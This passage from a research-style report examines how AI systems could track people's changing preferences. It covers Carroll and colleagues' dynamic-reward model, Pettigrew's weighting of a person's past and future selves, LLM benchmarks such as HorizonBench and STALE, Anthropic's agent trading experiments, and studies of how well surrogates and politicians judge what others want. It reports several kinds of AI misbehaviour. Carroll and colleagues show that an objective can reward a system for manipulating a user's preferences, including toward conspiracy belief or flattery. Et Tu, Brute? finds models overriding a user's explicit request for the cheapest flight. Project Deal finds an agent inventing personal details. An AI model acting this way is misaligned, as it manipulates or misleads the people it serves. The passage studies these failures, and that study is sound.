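So far the carers' wishes have changed independently of what the system does. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. They extend a standard model of sequential choice, the *Markov decision process*, which consists of possible states of the world, available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Their *dynamic reward* process is the tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, and both can depend on what the system does.

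In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would want always to see them, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best by both standards, and they call such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

Suppose the designers score each step by what Bob thinks at the time, as a recommender system does when it counts clicks. The first exposure scores −100, but it turns Bob into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so the best policy on this objective is to convert him. More generally, if changing a preference lowers the score by C once and then raises it by g at every later step, the change produces a net gain after more than C/g later steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result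 for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. The change is optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward attainable after it is higher than the best attainable without it.

Suppose the system at the day centre is set to maximise carers' satisfaction minus cost. Tired carers rate the present hours 4. Moving the hours would raise the rating to 7 but cost 2, for a net score of 5. Weekly messages about how little other councils offer would raise the rating to 6 at almost no cost. The system therefore scores higher by sending the messages than by giving carers the hours they want, even if no one intended this. After the messages, the carers' preference matches the present hours, but their interest in rest has not changed.

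A shorter horizon gives a system less time to benefit from influencing users, but it doesn't remove the incentive when the benefit is immediate. Clickbait gets a click today and erodes the user's trust in later recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

### Whose standard to use

The formal structure does not include the fact that manipulation produced Bob's later self, which is why it seems natural to side with his earlier one. The same numbers could describe a carer who refuses respite care, tries it after some pressure, and then would not give it up. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may be impossible to identify from the structure alone.

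Always using the earlier self's standard also causes problems. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one, and draws him back if he drifts away. Retraining the system may not free him, since he would keep asking for more of the same. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it once he was one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he was miserable. Using the final self's standard gives the system even more freedom to change people, because the objections of earlier selves no longer count. Carroll and colleagues compare this with training language models on people's judgements after they have read a reply, which can reward flattery.

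The paper compares eight objectives and finds a fault in each. Scoring by the preferences people would have had without the system gives up on helping them improve those preferences, and can still reward influence. Forbidding any influence on how preferences develop often leaves doing nothing as the only option. Privileging one set of preferences requires someone to decide first which set is correct. The paper's own most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every preference the person could come to have rates it at least as good as inaction, then picks an allowed policy that no other beats by every standard. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy allowed.

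That proposal depends heavily on what counts as inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to define. At the day centre, leaving the hours alone is itself a decision, and it is wearing the carers out. If a rule treats it as the neutral baseline, any possible self who likes things as they are can veto a change.

The examples are toy problems with made-up numbers. They prove that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it does. They also assume that the designers know every reward function and how it changes. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their argument, because even full knowledge doesn't settle which standard to use. They add that people often help one another acceptably without any such theory.

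### Present, past and future selves

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) treats the choice of standard as a problem of combining the values a person holds at different times. Rational choice depends on what a person believes and values, but values change. In one case, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to charity once he retires, and the decision is binding. He wants to accept, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children.

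Pettigrew's answer is to take a weighted average of how each self values an outcome:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ, where the weights α add up to 1.

The person then multiplies these averages by the probabilities they assign today and chooses the option with the highest total. Beliefs need no averaging because all selves aim at the truth, so present beliefs can take into account what is known about the other selves, but values have no comparable shared target. Suppose Fernando now values the gift to charity at 10 and the gift to his children at 4, and will later value them at 3 and 8. With weight w on the present self and 1 − w on the later self, charity scores 3 + 7w and the children 8 − 4w. Charity has the higher score if w is above 5/11, about 0.45.

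The answer depends on w, which the formula does not supply. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes this her main objection. Pettigrew argues that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favours charity in Fernando's case. Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, who would now rather spend the money on quirky portraits but will prefer charity when she retires. Weighting by closeness favours the portraits, but it seems at least as reasonable to favour the self with the better values. Burri does not think that any other decision theory could do much better. The objection is more serious for an officer or a system designer, who would be setting the weights for somebody else's selves.

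Pettigrew himself also points out that the verdict can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. In his example, he may adopt a child, Sophie, whose temperament he will learn about over ten years. Adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1 when the outcomes are described coarsely, but adopting scores 0 when they are described finely. However, the calculation in the 2018 draft mistakenly gives a one-in-six chance that Sophie is an introvert while he is certain, on good evidence, that she is an extrovert. With probabilities that fit his set-up, adopting scores 2 under both descriptions. The verdict can still depend on the description if his later values depend on facts about Sophie that his evidence does not reveal. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about, which would be hard to do with a council's attendance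 form.

L. A. Paul doubts that people can know enough to fill in such a formula. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), all your friends have become vampires and recommend it. You cannot know what it is like until you become one, and your friends now judge by vampires' preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches something that nothing else can and changes what a person cares about. Facts about how people generally respond are useful but incomplete, and she suggests choosing by whether you want to discover who you will become.

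Critics reply that people can foresee more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind argues that people can build on experiences such as babysitting to imagine it. Paul answers Harman that for someone with enough such experience, parenthood would no longer be transformative. This protects Paul's thesis but leaves open how many real decisions it covers. Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion with an argument that matters for any system that learns from other people's reports. If half of new parents call childbirth miraculous, a woman knows that she has a 50% chance of finding it so only if she can rule out belonging to a group for whom the figure is different. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care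 home has the same difficulty with statistics about other daughters.

*Choosing to be changed* objects that Paul's positive advice, to choose in order to find out what an experience is like, leaves out moral reasons and the identity a person already has. The daughter may have promised her father that he could stay at home, and curiosity about her life afterwards does not release her from that promise.

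Officials cannot always resolve these problems by asking whether a decision leaves people better off in their own judgement. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this test ambiguous when the intervention itself produces the preferences by which people later judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, similarly conclude that people might be happy with either outcome of a life-changing choice, so the test does not pick one, although considerations of welfare may. A council that helped some daughters to keep their fathers at home and others to find a care home could survey both groups a year later, find both content, and still not know which kind of help to offer the next family.

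## Tests of language models on what people want now

Somebody has to notice that a person has changed before the question of whose standard to use arises. In 2026 several research groups tested whether language models notice such changes. Most of the groups invented people, generated long conversations between each person and an AI assistant, and placed a life event somewhere in the text. Li and colleagues point out that real conversations do not record when or why a preference changed, so nobody could use them to check a model's answers.

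### How HorizonBench works

Li and colleagues built the HorizonBench test. One of its invented users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she asks an assistant for support after a break-up and responds warmly to stories and imagery. During the autumn her restaurant has a fire and she wins a national award. The program that generates her life also changes the support she wants from stories to step-by-step plans. She mentions events like these in her life to the assistant but does not say that her preference has changed. In December, the day before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost.

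The model then chooses among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the debate. Another tells a story like those she liked in September. The rest ask reflective questions, list quick tips or offer sympathy. All five would suit the situation, so the model has to work out from her history which one she would want now. Including the September style lets Li and colleagues see when a model is still relying on a preference she no longer has.

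The November 2026 version has 4,245 such questions about 360 users. The histories each cover six months and average 163,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a 400-page book. In 59% of the questions, the preference has changed since the user first expressed it.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. When the outdated reply was among the options, models chose it in 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen evenly among the four wrong options. Average accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. All 25 models showed both patterns.

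### Forgetting or failing to update

A model might choose the outdated reply because it lost track of something the user said in those 400 pages. To distinguish this from a failure to update, Li and colleagues asked two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences. The models answered once with the full history and once with only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. In another run, Li and colleagues added one sentence in which the user states the change.

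| What the model read | Astra: correct | Astra: chose outdated reply | Argon: correct | Argon: chose outdated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Keeping only the relevant conversations cut the median text from 117,000 tokens to 5,300, but neither model improved. This suggests that finding the evidence was not the main problem. Adding one sentence that stated the conclusion raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Similarly, the day centre's system might read a note about the daughter's new badge but keep recommending the January hours until the officer typed in that she now needs a later finish.

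Astra's result is more secure than Argon's. An irrelevant sentence in the same place, about clearing out an email inbox, did not change Astra's score, while a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised the score by 17 points. Argon gained about 5 points from the irrelevant sentence and 7 from the paraphrase, so part of its improvement may not have come from being told about the change.

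In 109 of the 200 questions, the life event was the only evidence that the preference had changed. Astra answered 20% of these correctly when given the relevant conversations, no better than guessing. Argon answered 51% correctly, so it quite often inferred the new preference from the event alone. This is evidence against the blanket claim that AI systems do not perceive shifts.

Other results also count against forgetting as the main explanation. Li and colleagues generated shorter histories in which a preference came up again within two weeks of the user expressing it. Accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, as expected with less to remember, but the gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points. They also replaced the full history with the ten turns that a search tool rated most relevant to the question, and all five models tested did worse. A search based on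 the question tends to miss the conversation about the life event because the two share little content. For example, a conversation about a fire doesn't mention how someone likes to be encouraged. One standard tool found the conversation with the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

Answering from written notes also lowered scores. Astra and Argon read the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words of notes, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. Using only these notes, Astra scored 21.5% and Argon 42.0%, both lower than when they answered from the conversations themselves. A council that relied on a system's case summaries could lose cues in the same way, because a system that doesn't recognise why an event matters is unlikely to record it.

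Updating is only part of the difficulty. Astra chose a wrong reply about half the time even after the user had stated the change. It may have given the preference too little weight and chosen a reply that seemed to suit the moment better, or it may have interpreted the replies differently from the program that wrote them. When Li and colleagues showed the two models one reply at a time and asked which preference it reflected, both agreed with the benchmark's label for about 82% of replies. The 25 models also averaged only 27.9% on unchanged preferences, where they had nothing to update.

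### Weaknesses of the benchmark

Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history, which left 4,245 of 45,006 candidates. This filter removes questions that a model could answer from the replies alone, but it also favours questions where the most natural-looking reply is wrong, which is why a model can score below chance. When they loosened the filter to admit questions that at least three of the five models had missed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The headline figure of 52.8% is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant misjudges people in ordinary use.

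Accuracy was slightly lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points in each of three question sets written by different language models. The tendency to choose the outdated reply varied more between sets. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors on the questions written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two sets, close to the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. The excess therefore comes almost entirely from o3's questions, which make up less than a quarter of the total. The 25% baseline also assumes that the four wrong replies are equally tempting, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

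The users are synthetic, and a language model produced the correct answers, such as that a given event would lead a user to want plans instead of stories. Real people might react differently. A restaurant owner, for example, might want more comfort after a fire. To check the answers, Li and colleagues had three people answer each of 60 questions. The majority chose the benchmark's answer for 86.7% of the questions, and all three people chose it for 70%. Where the life event was the only evidence, the majority chose the benchmark's answer for 83.3%.

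This check supports the answer key, but it does not show that people would beat the models, or how accurately people read one another in real life. The annotators read the user's profile and the user's side of the one relevant conversation. They knew which preference was in question and what it had been before, and chose between short labels. The models had to find all this in a long history and recognise the preference in a finished reply. Li and colleagues say that testing people on full histories would not be a meaningful comparison, because each history is as long as a book. On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the benchmark's answer, the 25 models averaged 29.9%, Astra scored 33.3% and Argon 76.2%, all with the full history. Argon came fairly close to the annotators' level under harder conditions.

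### Thirteen weeks of real preferences

To make the invented lives realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people through seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, such as how much they liked spicy food, crowds or taking risks. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again. Li and colleagues have released the dataset, which has 83,024 ratings.

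The estimate that 17.5% of events change preferences comes from 470 of these planned events. An event counted only if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The share would be 70% with a threshold of one point and 7% with a threshold of four. The right threshold depends on the decision. A council probably wouldn't reopen its timetable because a carer's rating of early mornings fell from five to four, but it might if the rating fell from six to two.

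The estimate counts every shift in ratings after an event as a change, but people's ratings also vary when nothing has happened. It doesn't subtract this background variation, so the share caused by events could be lower. Almost all participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They also chose their events in advance. Preferences may change more often or more sharply in people facing events they didn't choose, such as a husband whose wife has just been diagnosed with dementia.

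The study also asked participants to forecast their own ratings for later surveys. Li and colleagues note that these forecasts can be used to test for *projection bias*, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. If people have this bias, asking a carer in January what she will want in June would be an unreliable way to predict a shift.

### Memories that have gone out of date

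HorizonBench tests whether a model prefers the right reply, but an assistant also has to act on what it has understood. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one example, a user says he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. Chao and colleagues asked about the same change in different ways. A direct question might be whether the user still cycles to work. A loaded request takes the old situation for granted, such as asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". An open request, such as asking for help with this week's commute, mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

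They also varied how directly the new remark bore on the old one. For example, setting up utilities in Portland bears directly on an earlier remark about living in Seattle, while a broken leg bears on an earlier remark about cycling only through its consequences. The table gives the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing system they tested, and of CUPMEM, a memory system they built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

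| How the question treats the change | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct change | Gemini 3.1 Pro, change by consequence | CUPMEM, direct change | CUPMEM, change by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about it directly | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Takes the old situation for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Leaves it for the model to apply | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. The low scores on loaded requests, which take an outdated belief for granted, are the most worrying for an office, because officials rarely ask a system whether an old belief still holds. An officer who doesn't know that the carers' wishes have changed is more likely to type "since the carers are happy with ten to four, draft next year's rota". On these results, most models would draft it, including some that can describe the change when asked about it.

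Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, an existing memory system. When a new remark came in, LightMem usually found the old memory it affected, but classified only 3.3% of these memories as needing changes. Its store then held both the old and new versions. When a remark arrives, CUPMEM checks whether older memories still hold and marks those that don't as stale. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMEM got much better at rejecting false assumptions, but it remained worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at applying a change nobody had mentioned. *PACMI* (2026), a later proposal, would also track which memories depend on which, and would keep outdated ones as history instead of deleting them. That history could help an accountable officer answer a councillor who asks what the council believed in January.

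Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so the benchmark never penalises a system for discarding a memory that is still correct. That may overstate the performance of CUPMEM, which is built to look for stale memories. Some of the inferences are also weaker than the one about the broken leg. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there, though the user might be on holiday.

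The finding that models do worse when preferences change predates both benchmarks. PersonaMem, a 2025 benchmark by Bowen Jiang and colleagues, tested models on multi-session conversations with user profiles that develop over time. According to Li and colleagues, models were also less accurate on changing preferences than on fixed ones in its second version. Neither version included the old preference as a possible answer, so a model could have answered wrongly either because it forgot what the user said or because it failed to update.

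### Telling a model how the user feels

A user's situation can also change from one hour to the next. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt to such changes. They gave three models 127 questions, each with either no description of the user's state or one of six, such as an anxious person seeking reassurance or a driven one who wants action. The models' answers changed when a description was present but were much the same whichever description it was. Because the prompt stated the user's condition, the models didn't have to notice or infer it, so any error was in how they weighed it.

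The evidence for this failure is weak. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B) are old, and the test for differences between descriptions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Most of the questions came from a global opinion survey, and an anxious user and a confident one may well deserve similar answers to such questions.

Harry and colleagues also tested three *reward models*, programs that score replies during training. When the researchers added that the user was distressed, one model gave the same reply a higher score and the other two gave it a lower one. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore unintentionally train an assistant to favour or neglect distressed users.

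The same work contains an often-cited estimate that 72 to 74% of the variation in people's expressed psychology lies within persons, from one situation to the next. Harry and colleagues calculated it from three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 users. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that they did not remove measurement noise. Noise alone could produce a similar figure. If the scores were pure noise, the average of a person's three posts would still have a third of the variance of a single post. Counting that as a difference between people gives a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%, and leaves 75% within persons. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates their between-person share, and they point to signs of real signal, such as higher neuroticism scores in a forum about suicide. But their two methods of scoring the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on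 average. People's states surely vary, but this estimate is weak evidence of how much.

### When an inference outweighs a request

The models in HorizonBench and STALE gave too little weight to what they could have inferred about a user. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mistake in *Et Tu, Brute?*. They gave 13 models access to the profile or email inbox of an invented user and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list. The 32 users made identical requests but differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, recommending flights that cost $198 more on average.

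Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users might be good service when the request is neutral, as Priyanshu and colleagues admit, since a wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against other factors. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap fell to about $20, so these models mostly did as the user asked. A price limit in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, which suggests that they had interpreted "cheapest" as cheap for someone like this user.

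The models correctly inferred the user's wealth from cues such as an email about investments, but wrongly let it count against a wish the user had just expressed. More information did not reliably make this worse. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 on flights after opening two emails but $59 with the whole inbox, perhaps because the financial emails stood out less among the others. Hiding the user's job or neighbourhood usually left the gap in place or widened it, while hiding the financial information removed most of it.

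Training a model to infer more readily from life events might improve its score on HorizonBench but also make it more likely to overrule a plain request. The cases differ partly in the age of the request. Mei Ling Chen's liking for stories was months old and events had intervened, whereas the traveller asked for the cheapest flight just before the model answered. But a recent request can also be a poor guide to a person's interest, so a system that always followed the latest instruction would sometimes be wrong. The daughter, for example, says no to new hours because she fears losing a day.

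### Agents that act on one interview

All of these users were invented. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has run two experiments in which AI agents acted for real people. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded with one another for a week without checking any deal with the people they represented. Anthropic says nobody should deploy such agents this way. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants rated the deals as fair on average.

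One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic observes that a person would probably not have bought the duplicate, but finds it uncanny how accurately Claude had modelled his taste. In this report's terms, the agent identified his preference but misjudged his interest, because a second identical snowboard was of little use to him. The agent seems not to have learned in the interview what he had at home, and he could not step in before the purchase. Asking him before completing the deal would probably have prevented the mistake.

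Another agent explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic lists this among the details Claude made up. An assistant like those in HorizonBench that read this message might conclude that the person's life had changed and revise its view of what they wanted. Offices that let agents write to each other could have the same problem with their own records.

In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On items that sold more than once, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Participants hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. People's satisfaction is therefore a weak check on how well an agent served them, at least when they cannot see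 what a better agent would have achieved.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the follow-up, measured how accurately an agent could predict the preferences of the person it represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to exchange and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books. The agent put two books in the same order as the employee for 61% of the possible pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though chance would give 50%. It would be useful to compare this with how well a colleague could do after hearing the same conversation. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to the agents' limited information about participants, and less to how they traded.

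Both experiments used volunteers from Anthropic's staff, and neither was designed to study changes in what people want. But they do show how much depends on what a person thinks to mention in a brief interview.

### Groups, silence and the option to ask

Each assistant or agent in these tests served one person. The officer at the day centre has to decide for forty carers and the people they care for, whose interests can conflict. A model could correctly infer every carer's new preferences and still combine them badly, for instance by following the carers who write most often. In Project Deal, the agents represented people with opposing interests, but each bargained for its own side, and none had to find an outcome fair to both.

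HorizonBench also doesn't let the model ask questions. The model must pick one of five replies, even when a sensible assistant would say that a lot seems to have happened since September and ask whether a plan or a story would help more. In the Bayes example, asking was the best choice over a wide range of numbers. A model that answers badly when forced to guess might still serve people well if it recognised when it was unsure.

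All of these tests use text cues, so none of them tested whether a system that sees or hears people would notice an unwashed shirt or a flat tone of voice. The user in HorizonBench always mentions the life event, but carers who have stopped coming to meetings write nothing. Researchers could adapt HorizonBench to test whether an assistant notices this kind of withdrawal by leaving the life event out of the user's messages, making those messages shorter and less frequent, and recording whether the assistant asks how the user is.

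## How accurately people read what others want

The language models in these tests often missed a change in what an invented person wanted. The argument against delegation depends on the assumption that a person would have noticed it. Doctors, psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how well people judge what others want, and people do worse than that argument requires. In most of these studies, however, researchers questioned the judge and the person being judged at about the same time. The studies therefore measure how well people know a settled preference, and someone who knows a preference well can still miss a change in it.

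### Relatives who choose for a patient

When a patient can no longer decide about treatment and has named nobody to do so, most American states direct doctors to a *surrogate*, usually a spouse or close relative. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers can't check that choice with an unconscious patient, so they test surrogates' accuracy with patients who can still answer. They describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke with little hope of waking, and ask the patient whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer.

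*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

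Surrogates, who make medical decisions on a patient's behalf, correctly predict what the patient wants 54% to 68% of the time, according to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* overstates the case when it claims that they do no better than chance, since 68% over more than 19,000 answers is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

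Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes correctly 69% of the time, and those assigned by law 68%, according to *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, a news report on the review. Two of the reviewed studies tested whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made surrogates more accurate. One found no change, and the other found that accuracy fell slightly.

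*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review with median agreement of 71%, includes two small studies in which discussion did seem to help. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a member of the study team. The 50-pair result is only a correlation, and pairs who discuss preferences may know each other better in other ways.

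In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 people over 50 in Switzerland about their partners' wishes for the end of life, and compared their replies with the partners' own answers. On 11 questions with a four-point scale, the average person matched the partner's answer exactly on 5.1 and got the general direction right on 8.6. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt surer were more accurate, but people were overconfident overall.

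People who don't know what someone wants often fall back on what they would want themselves. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) found that surrogates did this when the patient's wishes were unclear. This works well enough when the two people have similar tastes, but an officer who has never looked after a parent has less to go on when guessing what a tired daughter caring for hers wants.

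### Guessing what most people want

A high score can also come from knowing what almost everybody chooses. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a test in which 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke, including tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. The figures allow a comparison with somebody who knows nothing about any patient and always gives the majority's answer. (The last row follows from the overall rate.)

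| Choice put to the patient | Surrogates right | Majority's answer right |
|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or tPA | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or tPA | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive clinical trial or tPA | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates were less accurate than the majority guess in every comparison. They identified only one of the five patients who would have refused tPA and two of the nineteen who wanted the clot removed. The usual statistic for this is *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person says yes. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. The comparison slightly overstates the accuracy of the majority guess, because the guess is based on the same patients it is tested on, but this makes little difference where nine in ten patients agree.

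Shalowitz and colleagues had tried something similar with a rule based on American opinion polls. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions such as coma. Many of the scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had to judge from the wording whether the outlook was good or bad.

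Surrogates who only matched the rule's overall accuracy may still have known something about the patients. They could have recognised some patients with unusual wishes but lost that advantage by misjudging patients with common ones. The rule gives the same answer for everyone in the same situation, so it is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority. If personal knowledge helps, the benefit should appear among those patients, but in the stroke study it barely did.

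### When the wishes have changed

A chapter extract published by the American Bar Foundation (2014) complains that research on surrogates is full of "Newlywed Game" designs, named after the television show in which couples predict each other's answers. It objects, among other assumptions, to the assumption that time stands still.

Overall accuracy can hide whether relatives are tracking changes in what patients want. Suppose 100 patients face a yes-or-no choice and 20 of them have changed their minds since last year. One group of relatives correctly remembers every patient's answer from last year and repeats it, so they are right about 80 patients but miss all 20 changes. A second group catches 15 of the 20 changes but wrongly thinks that 15 of the other 80 patients have changed, so they are right about 15 + 65 = 80 patients. Both groups score 80%, but only the second is tracking changes.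 To tell them apart, a researcher would have to question each patient and relative twice, some months apart, and report separate scores for patients who changed their minds and patients who did not.

Preferences change often enough for this to matter. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients kept their preferences about end-of-life care but about 30% changed them unpredictably. The psychologists Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus asked 401 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want, then asked them again a year later. The Los Angeles Times article *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills* reports that about a third had changed their minds, and most of those did not think they had.

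A husband who asks his wife whether she still feels the same may get a sincere but false yes. He would do better to ask the original question again and compare her answers. Similarly, the day centre would probably learn more by asking "what time would you like to come?" than "do the hours still suit you?"

People do act on cues when they cannot ask what someone wants. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* reviews 13 empirical studies of patients with severe brain damage, most of them based on interviews or observation. Relatives and staff inferred what these patients currently wanted from their behaviour and signs of pain. In one study, most of the surrogates read a will to live in the patient's non-verbal behaviour. They revised their view of what the patient wanted and let it influence treatment. But the patients could not confirm any of these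 readings, so the studies are evidence that people use cues, not that they read them correctly.

### Politicians and voters

Unlike a relative, who has one person to read, an official has to judge what a group wants. *Inaccurate Politicians* (Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well elected representatives do this. Politicians in Belgium, Canada and Germany estimated what percentage of the public supported each of eight prominent policy proposals. The study compared their estimates with surveys of at least 1,000 citizens per country, taken at about the same time. The surveyed citizens made the same estimates, as a benchmark for the politicians.

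| | 488 politicians | 6,653 citizens | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which side had the majority, out of 8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Average error in the percentage | 17.6 points | 20.9 points | 28.6 to 32.0 points |

Politicians misjudged which side the majority was on 29% of the time, even though estimates of exactly 50% counted as correct. Close calls explain only some of these mistakes, because 70% of them concerned proposals on which at least 60% of citizens took the same side. About one politician in five did no better than chance. Their estimates of what their own party's voters wanted, which the study also collected from Swiss politicians, were similarly inaccurate.

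Only 17% of politicians in Canada and 15% in Germany agreed to take part, so those who did may not be typical. But about three-quarters agreed in Belgium, and the results there were much the same.

The errors also tend to be in the same direction. Broockman and Skovron reported in 2018 that American politicians consistently overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Walgrave and colleagues found the same tendency in most politicians in the countries they studied. Averaging the estimates of twenty officials would cancel out random errors but not a shared bias, which a survey of constituents would correct.

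These politicians estimated opinion at only one point in time, so their estimates don't show whether they would have noticed a change. Someone who is off by 18 points seems unlikely to detect a five-point shift, although a politician whose error stays constant might still sense its direction.

### Imagining and asking

People often advise officials who want to understand the public to imagine being in the public's position. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether this works. Participants tried to read emotions from faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies and predict what their spouses liked. In a preliminary survey of 336 people, about two-thirds expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy on such tasks. Across the experiments it did not, and if anything it slightly reduced accuracy. Participants relied less on their own point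 of view when they took another person's perspective, but what they used instead was no better.

The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and some spent five minutes asking their partner about some or all of the statements.

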